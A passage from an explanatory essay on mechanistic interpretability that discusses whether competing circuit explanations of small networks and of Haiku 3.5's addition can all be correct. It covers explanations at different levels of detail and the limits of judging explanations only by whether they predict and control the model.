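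Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. Two explanations can place the same algorithm in different parts of the network and both be correct, for example when one neuron computes "at least one input is 1" and a neuron in the next layer copies it. Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as conflicting. Their criterion for a circuit was also weak, because it required only that the circuit work alone, and a pruned circuit can do that even if the full network doesn't use it. However, two different algorithms also passed the stricter swapping test.

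Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are also tiny compared with a language model, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss a quite different explanation only because it needs one more node.

### Different levels of detail

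One reply is that several explanations can all be true if they describe the network at different levels of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a chosen scale of precision. The right precision depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a much finer one.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues compare their graph for addition with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number's size along with its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so this description overlaps with the graph's two routes. Some important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, are hard to express as remainders, so the two explanations don't match completely, though both could be largely right.

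The claim that the model carried the one can't be defended as a coarser version of the graph, because it describes an intermediate step and implies a different result when someone disturbs the last digits. "The model added the two numbers" would be a coarser version, and it is true.

The reply also doesn't remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, since they kept both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification fixed. But part of the problem may come from the simplification. In the small XOR network above, h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1. Labelling it on or off discards the difference between two of its three values, and there is a choice of explanations only because the cut can be made in two places. Predicting the actual activations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require for explanatory faithfulness, would remove the choice. In a large model, though, predicting every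 activation exactly would bring back the unreadable list of numbers that the explanation was meant to replace.

Features don't have a single natural level of detail either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A box labelled "Texas" in a graph is therefore a group of features that the researchers put together at the level of detail they wanted.

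Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needs only to predict and control the model, so it doesn't matter if other explanations do this equally well. Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend an interpretability method against Makelov and colleagues' objection that a patch can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. This defence is reasonable if the explanation will be used on inputs like those already tested. But two explanations that have agreed so far may make different predictions on new inputs, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour is usually interested in those inputs.
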